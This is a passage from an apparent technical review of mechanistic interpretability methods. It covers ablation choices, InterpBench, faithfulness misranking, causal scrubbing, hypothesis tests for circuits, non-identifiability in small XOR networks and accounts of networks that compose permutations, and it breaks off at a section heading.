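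Zeros are not always better for searching. On IOI, ACDC's score fell from 0.869 with resampled values to 0.539 with zeros, but Wang and colleagues had found the reference circuit by path patching, which is a form of resampling. Whenever researchers grade a search by its overlap with a known circuit, the grade depends partly on whether the search and the reference circuit rely on similar ablations.

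### Training a network around a given circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known circuit but learns the weights by gradient descent. It builds on a technique called interchange intervention training. A small "high-level" model, such as a compiled program, specifies the steps of the algorithm, and the experimenter assigns each step to a component of the transformer to be trained. During training, the experimenter replaces a step's value on one input with its value on another, makes the same swap in the matching transformer component, and penalises the transformer if its output then differs from the high-level model's.

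The unassigned components can therefore compute anything that doesn't affect the results of these tests. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 with one of its three nodes. The assigned node could instead output 3x while the other two output x + 1 and 1 − x. The sum is always 3x + 2, and swapping the assigned node's value has exactly the predicted effect. But the other two nodes both depend on the input, and replacing either one alone makes the answer wrong.

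To discourage this, their stricter version also swaps the values of unassigned components, one at a time, and penalises the transformer if the answer changes. A third penalty keeps the output correct when nothing is swapped. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 follow compiled programs. The other has six layers with four heads each and follows a simplified IOI circuit with one duplicate token head, one S-inhibition head and one name mover.

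The stricter training worked by its own standard. When Gupta and colleagues resampled components outside the circuit, nearly all had no effect, and the worst one in the 16 main models changed the output on 9% of inputs. Mean ablation gave similar results. Under zero ablation, the outside components still had no effect in at least seven of the models, but in one model, setting a typical outside component to zero changed the output on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues consider two explanations, that the circuits are "not entirely true" or that zero ablation is unreliable.

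The training method suggests a more specific explanation. The penalty applies only if swapping a component's value changes the answer, so a component outside the circuit can contribute any constant, and the rest of the network can come to depend on it. Zero ablation removes that constant. The circuits in InterpBench are therefore known in the sense that training made them the parts that matter under resampling, on inputs from the task. Training enforced this only for single components, whereas faithfulness requires ablating all the outside components together. When Gupta and colleagues did this with means or zeros, some models lost much of their accuracy, especially those that output a number instead of a category. In such cases the known circuit fails the faithfulness test.

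These models are more like ordinary networks than compiled models are. Their weights are distributed much like those of a network trained only on the task, and ablating the parts ACDC removes affects the two kinds of network similarly. They also let researchers compare search methods with less guesswork about the right answer. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, whereas Conmy and colleagues' tests had left it unclear which was better. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. But Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection, and such small gradients would handicap a method that relies on a single gradient.

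That possibility weakens their suggestion that InterpBench is a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. The method could fail on InterpBench because of how its models were made. Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence that a method will work on language models, because each InterpBench model is tiny and runs a single algorithm, while a language model runs many at once in shared components.

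### Choosing between two circuits of equal size

Besides measuring overlap with a known circuit, these models can be used to test whether the more faithful of two circuits found by a search is also the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on ten InterpBench models and on four published circuits: IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes acronyms.

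Converting the InterpBench circuits from nodes to edges required more than copying the listed edges, because a node that stays in the circuit also sends its output along connections that the list omits. One circuit with 30 listed edges needed 587 edges to behave as it did when specified by nodes.

They then made candidates without a search method. From each reference circuit they removed some components at random and added the same number from outside it, so every candidate was the same size as the original. The swaps ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, usually with 30 candidates at each level. Equal size matters because a smaller circuit might do worse simply for having fewer components.

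Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score F is the negative KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts, under resampling, mean or zero ablation. The yardstick Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit's top answer agrees with the model's, always under resampling. (For greater-than, Q is the share of completions with a later year.) If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, faithfulness misranks the pair when

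Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The table gives the share of candidate pairs that F misranks. The figure in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the candidate that F ranks higher in those pairs.

| Task | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
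| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Ten InterpBench models | 0.7% to 16.3% | 1.1% to 21.6% | 8.4% to 70.2% |

On greater-than, choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation is slightly worse than choosing at random. But zero ablation is not always the worst. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with its edited versions, F misranked 33.9% of the pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation. Replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or the difference in probability did not eliminate misranking. Over all fourteen tasks, the three measures misranked between 3.7% and 6.1% of candidate pairs under resampling.

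The size of these errors also depends on the ablation. In the four language-model tasks, the median loss under resampling was one percentage point, and only 333 of the 2,879 errors caused a loss of five points or more. With 100 prompts and three sets of replacement values for each, one point is three answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. A difference that small could easily reverse on another sample, so the error rates under resampling include many near-ties. Under zero ablation, the median loss was 14 points, and 10,607 of the 16,234 errors caused a loss of at least five.

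### Misranking among the outputs of search methods

Researchers don't usually choose between randomly edited circuits, so Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks edges. They ran each method 30 times per task, for 1,680 runs in all, and compared only circuits of the same size from the same method. These are the misranking rates for the four language-model tasks.

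| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Under resampling, the rates are two to four times as high as for most of the edited circuits, probably because the circuits are more alike. The IOI circuits from EAP-IG, for example, agree with the model on 98% of answers on average, which leaves little room for one to be better than another. The median loss was 0.67 points, and only 36 of 959 errors led to a loss of five points or more. A researcher who picks the most faithful of several runs will often pick the wrong one by this measure, but will rarely lose much under resampling.

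A poor circuit can also rank high on faithfulness. The published circuit for Python documentation agrees with its model on only 34% of answers under resampling, and the searches found circuits that scored between 28% and 37% on average. Whichever of these circuits ranks highest, it leaves most of the model's behaviour on the task unexplained.

### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. During the test, the components in a circuit receive some of their inputs from an ablation, so they compute under conditions that never occur in the intact model. One circuit may perform better than another under these conditions without being closer to how the model normally works. Li and Janson's "spoofing", in which a replacement passes on false information, would be one form of context distortion.

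To test the explanation, they chose 100 pairs from the search results that differed by at least 0.5 points in Q and that F misranked on both sets of prompts. Without changing either circuit, they restored some of the excluded connections to their values in the intact model and checked whether F now ranked the circuit with the higher Q first. For each pair they tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the available groups of connections down to 5%. A selection counted as a success only if it corrected the ranking on both the validation and the held-out prompts.

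They reversed the error in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. Restoring 80% of the groups worked in 92 pairs, and restoring 5% still worked in 60. At 5%, a typical successful selection contained the 17 connections into a single component.

The experiment shows that F's preference can depend on a few signals from outside the circuits, but it is weaker evidence that those signals caused the error. With up to 50 attempts per pair, luck alone could produce many reversals. If a random selection had a 10% chance of reversing any ranking, right or wrong, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time. The attempts here were not independent, and the held-out prompts do guard against selections that work only on the prompts used in the search. But they do not test how easily a correct ranking would flip, which would require running the same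 search on correctly ranked pairs and counting how often it turns them into errors. Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls and do not claim that the successful selections are minimal or specific to particular locations. The 96% also covers only persistent errors that they selected, so it does not measure how many errors in general come from context distortion.

### A yardstick that uses resampling

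Q is itself a measure of faithfulness, because it compares the circuit's output with the model's while everything outside the circuit is ablated. When F also uses resampling, the two scores differ only in the prompts and in whether they compare the whole output distribution or the top answer. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a small shift in probability can change the top answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. The misranking rates under resampling therefore measure how often two versions of one test give conflicting rankings. They can't show that the test's conditions are wrong, because both versions share those conditions. Restoring normal signals also brings F closer to Q, which is odd because Q was measured without them.

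Q favours resampling by design, which puts F at a disadvantage when it uses zeros. The 53.4% on greater-than means that zero ablation and resampling rank the circuits very differently. If Q had also used zeros, F would probably have scored much better under zero ablation and worse under resampling. X-Proportion is a simple example of this disagreement, since its three-edge circuit is perfect under one ablation and broken under the other.

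Geng and colleagues defend Q by noting that the known InterpBench circuits score between 97% and 100% on it, and that scores generally fall as more of a circuit is swapped out. The drop shows that Q responds to damage. But Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models with resampling, so their circuits should do well under resampling. The high scores therefore cannot establish that resampling is the right choice for models trained in other ways.

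Some of the evidence against zero ablation depends less on Q. On the greater-than task, at least 26 of 30 candidates had a better F under zero ablation than the published circuit, although half of each candidate's edges had been replaced at random. In two of the InterpBench models, all 30 candidates that had lost three quarters of the known circuit had a better F than the circuit itself. Gao and Gao's experiment suggested that replacement values are unsuitable if random components do as well as the circuit, and zeros fail a similar check here. Zeros probably break the original circuit and the candidates alike, so KL divergence only ranks wrong outputs by how wrong they are. These results are a reason to distrust zero ablation on these tasks, but they don't justify resampling on every other task.

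Neither score shows whether a circuit gets its answers in the same way as the model, as Geng and colleagues note for Q. When the model's algorithm is known, researchers can test this more directly by swapping the value of one step while the rest of the network runs normally, then checking whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues use this test in training. It avoids ablating everything outside the circuit, but it requires knowing which step each component performs, which is what researchers are trying to find out in an ordinary language model.

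## Statistical tests of claims about circuits

Gao and Gao would not have noticed that their replacement values were unsuitable if they had not also scored random sets of heads. Without such a comparison, a faithfulness score is hard to interpret, because a large subgraph may reproduce the model's behavior no matter which edges it contains. In *MechRL*, for example, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges from a preselected set of 3,000. Any sufficiently large subgraph of that set met the faithfulness target, so meeting it was little evidence that the agent had kept the right edges.

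A score is also only an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to scores that lie between 0 and 1. With n independent draws, the measured average is within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average with a probability of at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 100 prompts give a margin of ±0.14, and a margin of ±0.01 takes about 18,400 prompts. A difference of a few points between two circuits can therefore easily be noise. The formula also assumes that the researcher fixed n in advance. Someone who watches the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, and a simple version that allows for constant checking gives ±0.26 at 100 prompts. These margins are cautious, and methods that adapt to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in Asiaee's experiments. Asiaee also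 found that some apparent differences between methods on IOI in GPT-2 small had no statistical support.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test replaces activations outside a circuit. Causal scrubbing also swaps activations inside it, to test a hypothesis about what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced the method. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small graph of understandable steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If a part matters only because it detects some property, its activation on any other input with that property should work just as well.

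In Redwood Research's example, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A detects whether the first number is above 3, part B detects whether the second is, part D combines the two results with OR, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. The algorithm draws a reference input at random, here (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. For each part that matters, it draws another input on which the supposed step has the same value, and for each part that doesn't matter, it draws any input.

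| Part | Supposed step | Must agree with | Input drawn | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Is either of the first two numbers above 3? | (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | Yes |
| A | Is the first number above 3? | (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) | Yes |
| B | Is the second number above 3? | (8, 0, 4) | (7, 2, 5) | No |
| C | None | Nothing | (1, 9, 2) | None |

Part A receives the first number from (4, 1, 9) and its other numbers from a random input, and part B receives the second number from (7, 2, 5) in the same way. Part D combines their outputs with C's output on (1, 9, 2). B outputs no instead of the yes it would output on the reference input, but the OR is still true, so the network should perform as it does on (5, 6, 7). The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average performance with the original.

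Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while another head checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Performance was scaled so that 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are shuffled. The model kept 88% of its performance when the hypothesis specified how the two heads get their information, 84% when it specified how the other head does, and 72% when it specified both. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

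Despite the 72% figure, the scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from always guessing the same probability. The percentage is high because the original model is very confident, which makes its loss under shuffled labels very large.

A second experiment tested accounts of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer language model. The simple account preserved only 35% of performance. Redwood Research then revised it to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include other pathways, which raised the figure to 86%.

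A large drop in performance is good evidence against a hypothesis, because the swaps would be harmless if it were true. But good performance doesn't confirm a hypothesis. A vague one permits few swaps, and the claim that the whole network somehow computes the answer permits no swaps that could lower performance. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot distinguish a part that detects one from a part that detects the other. Averages can also hide mistakes, since the scrubbed model may do better on some inputs and worse on others. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis that leaves out components like the negative name movers. Scrubbing removes their harmful effect, and this gain can offset the loss from scrubbing other components that the hypothesis missed. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary refine the hypothesis with the details that change the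 result most.

In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, wrote that few people had adopted it, partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". Shlegeris thinks the poor results reflect the quality of the explanations, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter replied that a published account of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under scrubbing.

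### Three tests of an ideal circuit

Causal scrubbing has no cut-off between good and bad hypotheses. Its swaps must fit the hypothesis exactly, yet researchers accept hypotheses that preserve less than 100% of performance. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is inconsistent. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use hypothesis tests, which have a cut-off. Each test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a "null hypothesis" were true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis if p is below 0.05.

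"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" describes an ideal circuit by three criteria: it performs the task as well as the model, the model cannot do the task without it, and it has no superfluous edges. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit meets the criterion, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject that hypothesis.

**Equivalence.** Let s be the score on one prompt, such as the logit difference. The null hypothesis is

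| P( s(C) > s(M) ) − ½ | < 0.1,

meaning that the circuit C outperforms the model M on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The statistic is the distance between the observed share and one half, and the test uses no random circuits. It counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that is much too strong on half the prompts and much too weak on the rest passes.

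**Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, across prompts, the complement's scores are statistically independent of the model's scores. The statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures dependence, including nonlinear dependence. Shi and colleagues shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a higher statistic than the real pairing. A complement can pass this test and still do the task, because a complement that did it equally well on every prompt would have a constant score, which is independent of anything.

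**Minimality.** For each edge e, Shi and colleagues measure how much the score changes on average when they remove it:

δ(e, C) = E | s(C) − s(C without e) |.

To measure the effect of removing a useless edge, they add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the change. They do this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis for a circuit edge e is that removing it has a larger effect than removing an added edge in more than 90% of cases, and the statistic is the observed share of such cases. If they can reject this for even one edge, the circuit fails. They divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges to limit false alarms from testing many edges. The comparison assumes that the added paths are useless. If some contain parts that the circuit wrongly left out, the test is too strict.

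Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two belong to compiled Tracr programs, X-Proportion and one that reverses a sequence. The other four are for IOI, greater-than, Python documentation, and induction in a two-layer model. The table also gives the share of prompts on which the circuit outperforms the model and the p-value for independence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
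|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr programs | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Conflicting results |

Unlike the compiled circuits, none of the discovered circuits meets every criterion. Shi and colleagues list the Python documentation circuit as passing the minimality test in their main results, but they report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added edges.

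The passes are weaker evidence than the failures, because a test with too few prompts may miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The induction circuit may therefore have passed the independence test partly because its dataset had only 40 text sequences.

### Minimality without a search

The IOI circuit fails Shi and colleagues' minimality test, although all 26 of its heads passed Wang and colleagues' version. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could remove any set of other heads before testing one. Shi and colleagues test edges and remove nothing else first, so they need only one knockout per edge and no search over subsets. They also replace Wang and colleagues' 1% threshold with a comparison to edges that are presumably useless.

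However, the test can reject redundant parts that the model does use, such as both inputs of an OR gate. Shi and colleagues partly checked for this by removing edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful, so these edges were not redundant with one another, at least under the ablation they used. In the IOI circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed more edges, which they attribute to components such as the negative name movers.

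### Comparison with random circuits

A circuit can fall short of the ideal and still be much better than a random selection of edges. Shi and colleagues therefore add two more flexible tests, in which a circuit passes if they can reject the null hypothesis. For each test they draw 100 random circuits, building each one by following random paths from input to output and combining them until the circuit has the desired number of edges.

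The sufficiency test compares faithfulness. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time, and the statistic is the share of random circuits that it beats. Suppose, for example, that a circuit has 200 edges and its logit difference is 0.4 away from the model's on average. We draw 100 random circuits of 200 edges, and 96 of them are further away. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the probability of beating at least 96 would be

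p = Σ C(100, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 96 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k circuits out of 100. This gives 0.024, so the circuit passes.

| Random circuits beaten, out of 100 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.58 | Fail |
| 95 | 0.058 | Fail |
| 96 | 0.024 | Pass |
| 100 | 0.00003 | Pass |

A score above 90 is not enough, because a circuit with a true rate of exactly 90% would score at least 90 more than half the time.

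Researchers can make the test harder by making the random circuits larger. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and Python documentation circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. The first result is less surprising than it looks, because a random circuit that kept each edge independently with a probability of 0.9 would contain all of 60 particular edges only 0.2% of the time. If the task depended on exactly the edges in the proposed circuit, a random circuit would match that circuit's faithfulness only when it contained all of them. Shi and colleagues compared the probability that a random circuit matches the proposed circuit's faithfulness with the probability that it contains all of that circuit's edges, and found that the induction circuit fits this pattern better than the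 Python documentation circuit.

The partial necessity test checks whether removing the proposed circuit does more damage than removing a random one. The null hypothesis is that it does so at most 90% of the time, and the test statistic is the share of comparisons in which it does. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the complement of the proposed circuit, but the Python documentation circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

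But when removed edges were given values from corrupted prompts, removing only the circuit did more damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than removing the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation. A likely reason is that a model whose every edge carries corrupted values gives its normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while a partly corrupted model can produce a more extreme wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

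Papers from 2026 also use random baselines of equal size. Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits for copying a sequence with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. Khadka replaced the agent's circuits for seven new tasks with random subgraphs of the same size, which had a normalised faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven.

These results are strong evidence that the choice of edges matters, but random circuits are easy to beat. A few hundred edges drawn at random from 32,000 will rarely connect into anything useful, so almost any search that selects for faithfulness should do better. Khadka also used a harder baseline, the same number of edges with the highest attribution scores. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful as this baseline on nine of ten tasks. But ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten, so beating either baseline does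 not make a circuit minimal.

A good circuit can also score worse than random ones if the scoring method is unsuitable. Under zero ablation, two of the known circuits that Geng and colleagues tested scored worse than all of their own heavily scrambled versions, so they would have failed a sufficiency test against those versions.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Comparing a circuit with random circuits tests the circuit but not the search that found it. A method that tries thousands of subgraphs may find a convincing one even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had run a standard analysis without correcting for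 the large number of comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B altered networks that lack the mechanism in question. If T is the quality of the explanation, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of altered networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

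Twenty altered networks are enough for the p-value to fall below 0.05, since the lowest it can be is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The type of alteration determines what the test can rule out. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned, while randomising only the later blocks preserves what is already in the word embeddings. Other options include shuffling the labels and using checkpoints from early in training.

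*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this kind of test not to circuits but to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives random processing. But a probe's success on those layers is no evidence that training taught them to compute it.

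*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes Shi and colleagues' tests as the closest existing practice for circuits. An equivalent test of a search method would run the same search on randomised networks and compare how faithful each resulting circuit is to its own network. This would be stricter than a comparison with random edges, because the search would also have selected the circuits used for comparison.

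*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two controls for a direction in a model's activations that supposedly represents which answer option a cue points to. The first is a random direction with the same statistical properties as typical activations, which tests whether any ordinary direction would affect the output. The second comes from shuffling the options in the training data and repeating the entire fitting procedure, which tests whether the procedure alone could produce the effect. The second control was stricter, and only it separated real effects from spurious ones.

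*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four sources of error, some of which statistical tests address better than others. More data and corrections for multiple comparisons reduce estimation error. Testing altered networks helps when a measurement does not support the claim based on it, as when researchers take a successful probe as proof that the network computes something. If even the best available explanation fits poorly, reporting its remaining error shows this. The fourth source is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Each may beat every random baseline with a tiny p-value, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right.

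## Small networks in which rival explanations can be compared in full

To count how many explanations fit a network equally well, researchers have to test every candidate. Nobody can do this for GPT-2 small, but it is feasible for a network with a handful of neurons. Méloux and colleagues did it for networks that compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. They wanted to know whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. Researchers seldom state the assumption that they do, but Méloux and colleagues collected phrases that imply it, such as Wang and colleagues' aim to "discover the circuit".

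### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as a circuit together with the algorithm it carries out, and researchers can look for either one first.

The circuit-first strategy is to find a subgraph that reproduces the network's output and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Méloux and colleagues read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A threshold turns the neuron's activation into 0 or 1, and the gate must produce that value from the 0s and 1s of the neurons that feed it, on all four possible inputs.

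The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Researchers test whether the chosen neurons do so with an interchange intervention, the kind of swap used to train the InterpBench models. They run the network on a "base" input but set those neurons to the values they take on a "source" input, then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

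Suppose the algorithm is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and one neuron carries the value of "A or B". Let the base input be (0, 0) and the source input be (1, 1). The swap sets "A or B" to 1, while "not (A and B)" keeps its base value of 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. This is a demanding prediction because XOR is 0 on both inputs, so the network could not produce a 1 by repeating its answer to either.

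The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (1/N²) · Σ [ network(b, s) = algorithm(b, s) ],

where the sum runs over every base b and source s, N is the number of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. For XOR there are 16 pairs. A middling score means little, since in 11 of the 16 pairs the swap in this example should leave the answer unchanged. A neuron with no influence on the output would therefore score 69%.

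### How many explanations fit XOR

In one network trained on XOR, the circuit-first search found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search did not give a unique answer either, since Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score.

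A second network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. One of its twelve sparsest circuits has two neurons in the first hidden layer (call them P and Q), two in the second (R and S) and the output neuron. This circuit alone has 24 readings, and these two contradict each other:

| Neuron | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| P | "A and B are not both 1" | "Neither A nor B is 1" |
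| Q | "Neither A nor B is 1" | "A and B are not both 1" |
| S | P and not Q | Q and not P |
| Output | Same as S | Same as S |

Both readings compute XOR by the same formula but swap the roles of P and Q. Either neuron fits both roles because its activation is high when neither input is 1, medium when one is, and low when both are. With a threshold between high and medium, the neuron computes "neither", and with a threshold between medium and low, it computes "not both". Describing the neuron as a yes-or-no gate means choosing one of these, although the neuron distinguishes three cases.

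The readings also differ on the output neuron. In both readings above, R is 1 when the inputs are equal and S is 1 when they differ, so R and S never have the same value on ordinary inputs. "Same as S", "not R", "S and not R" and "R implies S" therefore all describe the output correctly, and no ordinary input can separate these four gates. One could separate them by changing R alone, which should flip the output if it is "not R" but leave it unchanged if it is "same as S".

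Interchange interventions make changes of this kind, and they narrow the choice. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and found that only four could be placed in this network, in a total of twelve ways. All twelve assign "A and B" or its negation to Q and never to P, which supports the second reading in the table. This doesn't quite refute the first reading, because the interventions tested the whole network, while the readings describe a circuit with parts removed.

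The raw counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two of the four formulas, "not (A and B), and (A or B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", are the same statement rearranged, and a neuron that carries "both" also carries "not both". Many of the 24 readings differ only in the gate they give to a neuron that the output then ignores. But some differences are substantive. In half of the twelve placements, P carries "A or B" or its negation. Each of these has an otherwise identical counterpart that instead uses the third neuron of the first layer, which the five-neuron circuit doesn't contain.

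The median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, probably because a neuron that contributes to several outputs has to satisfy more conditions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers alone of a network that classifies digits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions that exhaustive studies of toy models have found many incompatible explanations of random networks too. The problem is worst when researchers may transform the activations in any way before matching them to an algorithm, because a match then provably exists under broad conditions.

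### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

A computer generated the rival explanations in the XOR experiments. For networks trained on group operations, they came from three research teams that studied the same kind of small model and independently reached different conclusions.

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the hours on a clock under addition. The main example here is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two elements, x and y, and has to name the result. It has one hidden layer, and its score for a possible answer z is

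f(z | x, y) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[ lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) ].

Each neuron i thus amounts to three lists of 120 numbers: what it adds for each x, what it adds for each y, and how it affects each answer. Researchers can inspect all these numbers and test all 14,400 input pairs, which makes the conditions close to ideal for interpretability research.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Representations that cannot be broken down into smaller ones are called irreducible representations, or "irreps". In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get the matrix of the result, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of that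 matrix times ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. If z is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations in the plane, the trace is 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the right answer and z, so it is largest when θ is 0.

Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence from a network with 128 hidden neurons. First, two irreps accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. These were "sign", which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and "standard", which uses four-by-four matrices. Second, the same two irreps accounted for all of the input weights and about 94% of the output weights. Third, the researchers could recover the matrix of the result almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Fourth, removing the directions that carry this matrix for the standard irrep raised the loss from about 0.000002 to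 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing, while removing other directions in the hidden layer did not raise it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron takes only a few distinct values, which correspond to simple facts about where a permutation sends an item. The permutations that share such a fact, for example all those that move the item in place 5 to place 1, form a coset of a subgroup.

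One of their examples is a neuron that registers whether the combined permutation moves an item from place 5 to place 1. The permutation applied first moves the item to some place j, so the one applied second has to move an item from j to 1. The neuron adds one number for each permutation:

| Place j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first permutation moves 5 to j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
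| Number if the second permutation moves j to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both permutations use the same j, the two numbers cancel and the combined permutation moves 5 to 1. Otherwise, the sum is nonzero and the combined permutation doesn't move 5 to 1. Because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, the network needs further neurons with the signs reversed to detect those sums. There are 25 facts of the form "the item in place i ends up in place k", and together they identify a permutation of five items.

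Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of permutations of five and six items. In over 99.2% of the neurons, activations varied less within cosets than across all permutations, and in most of these the variation within cosets nearly disappeared. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

### The evidence that divided them

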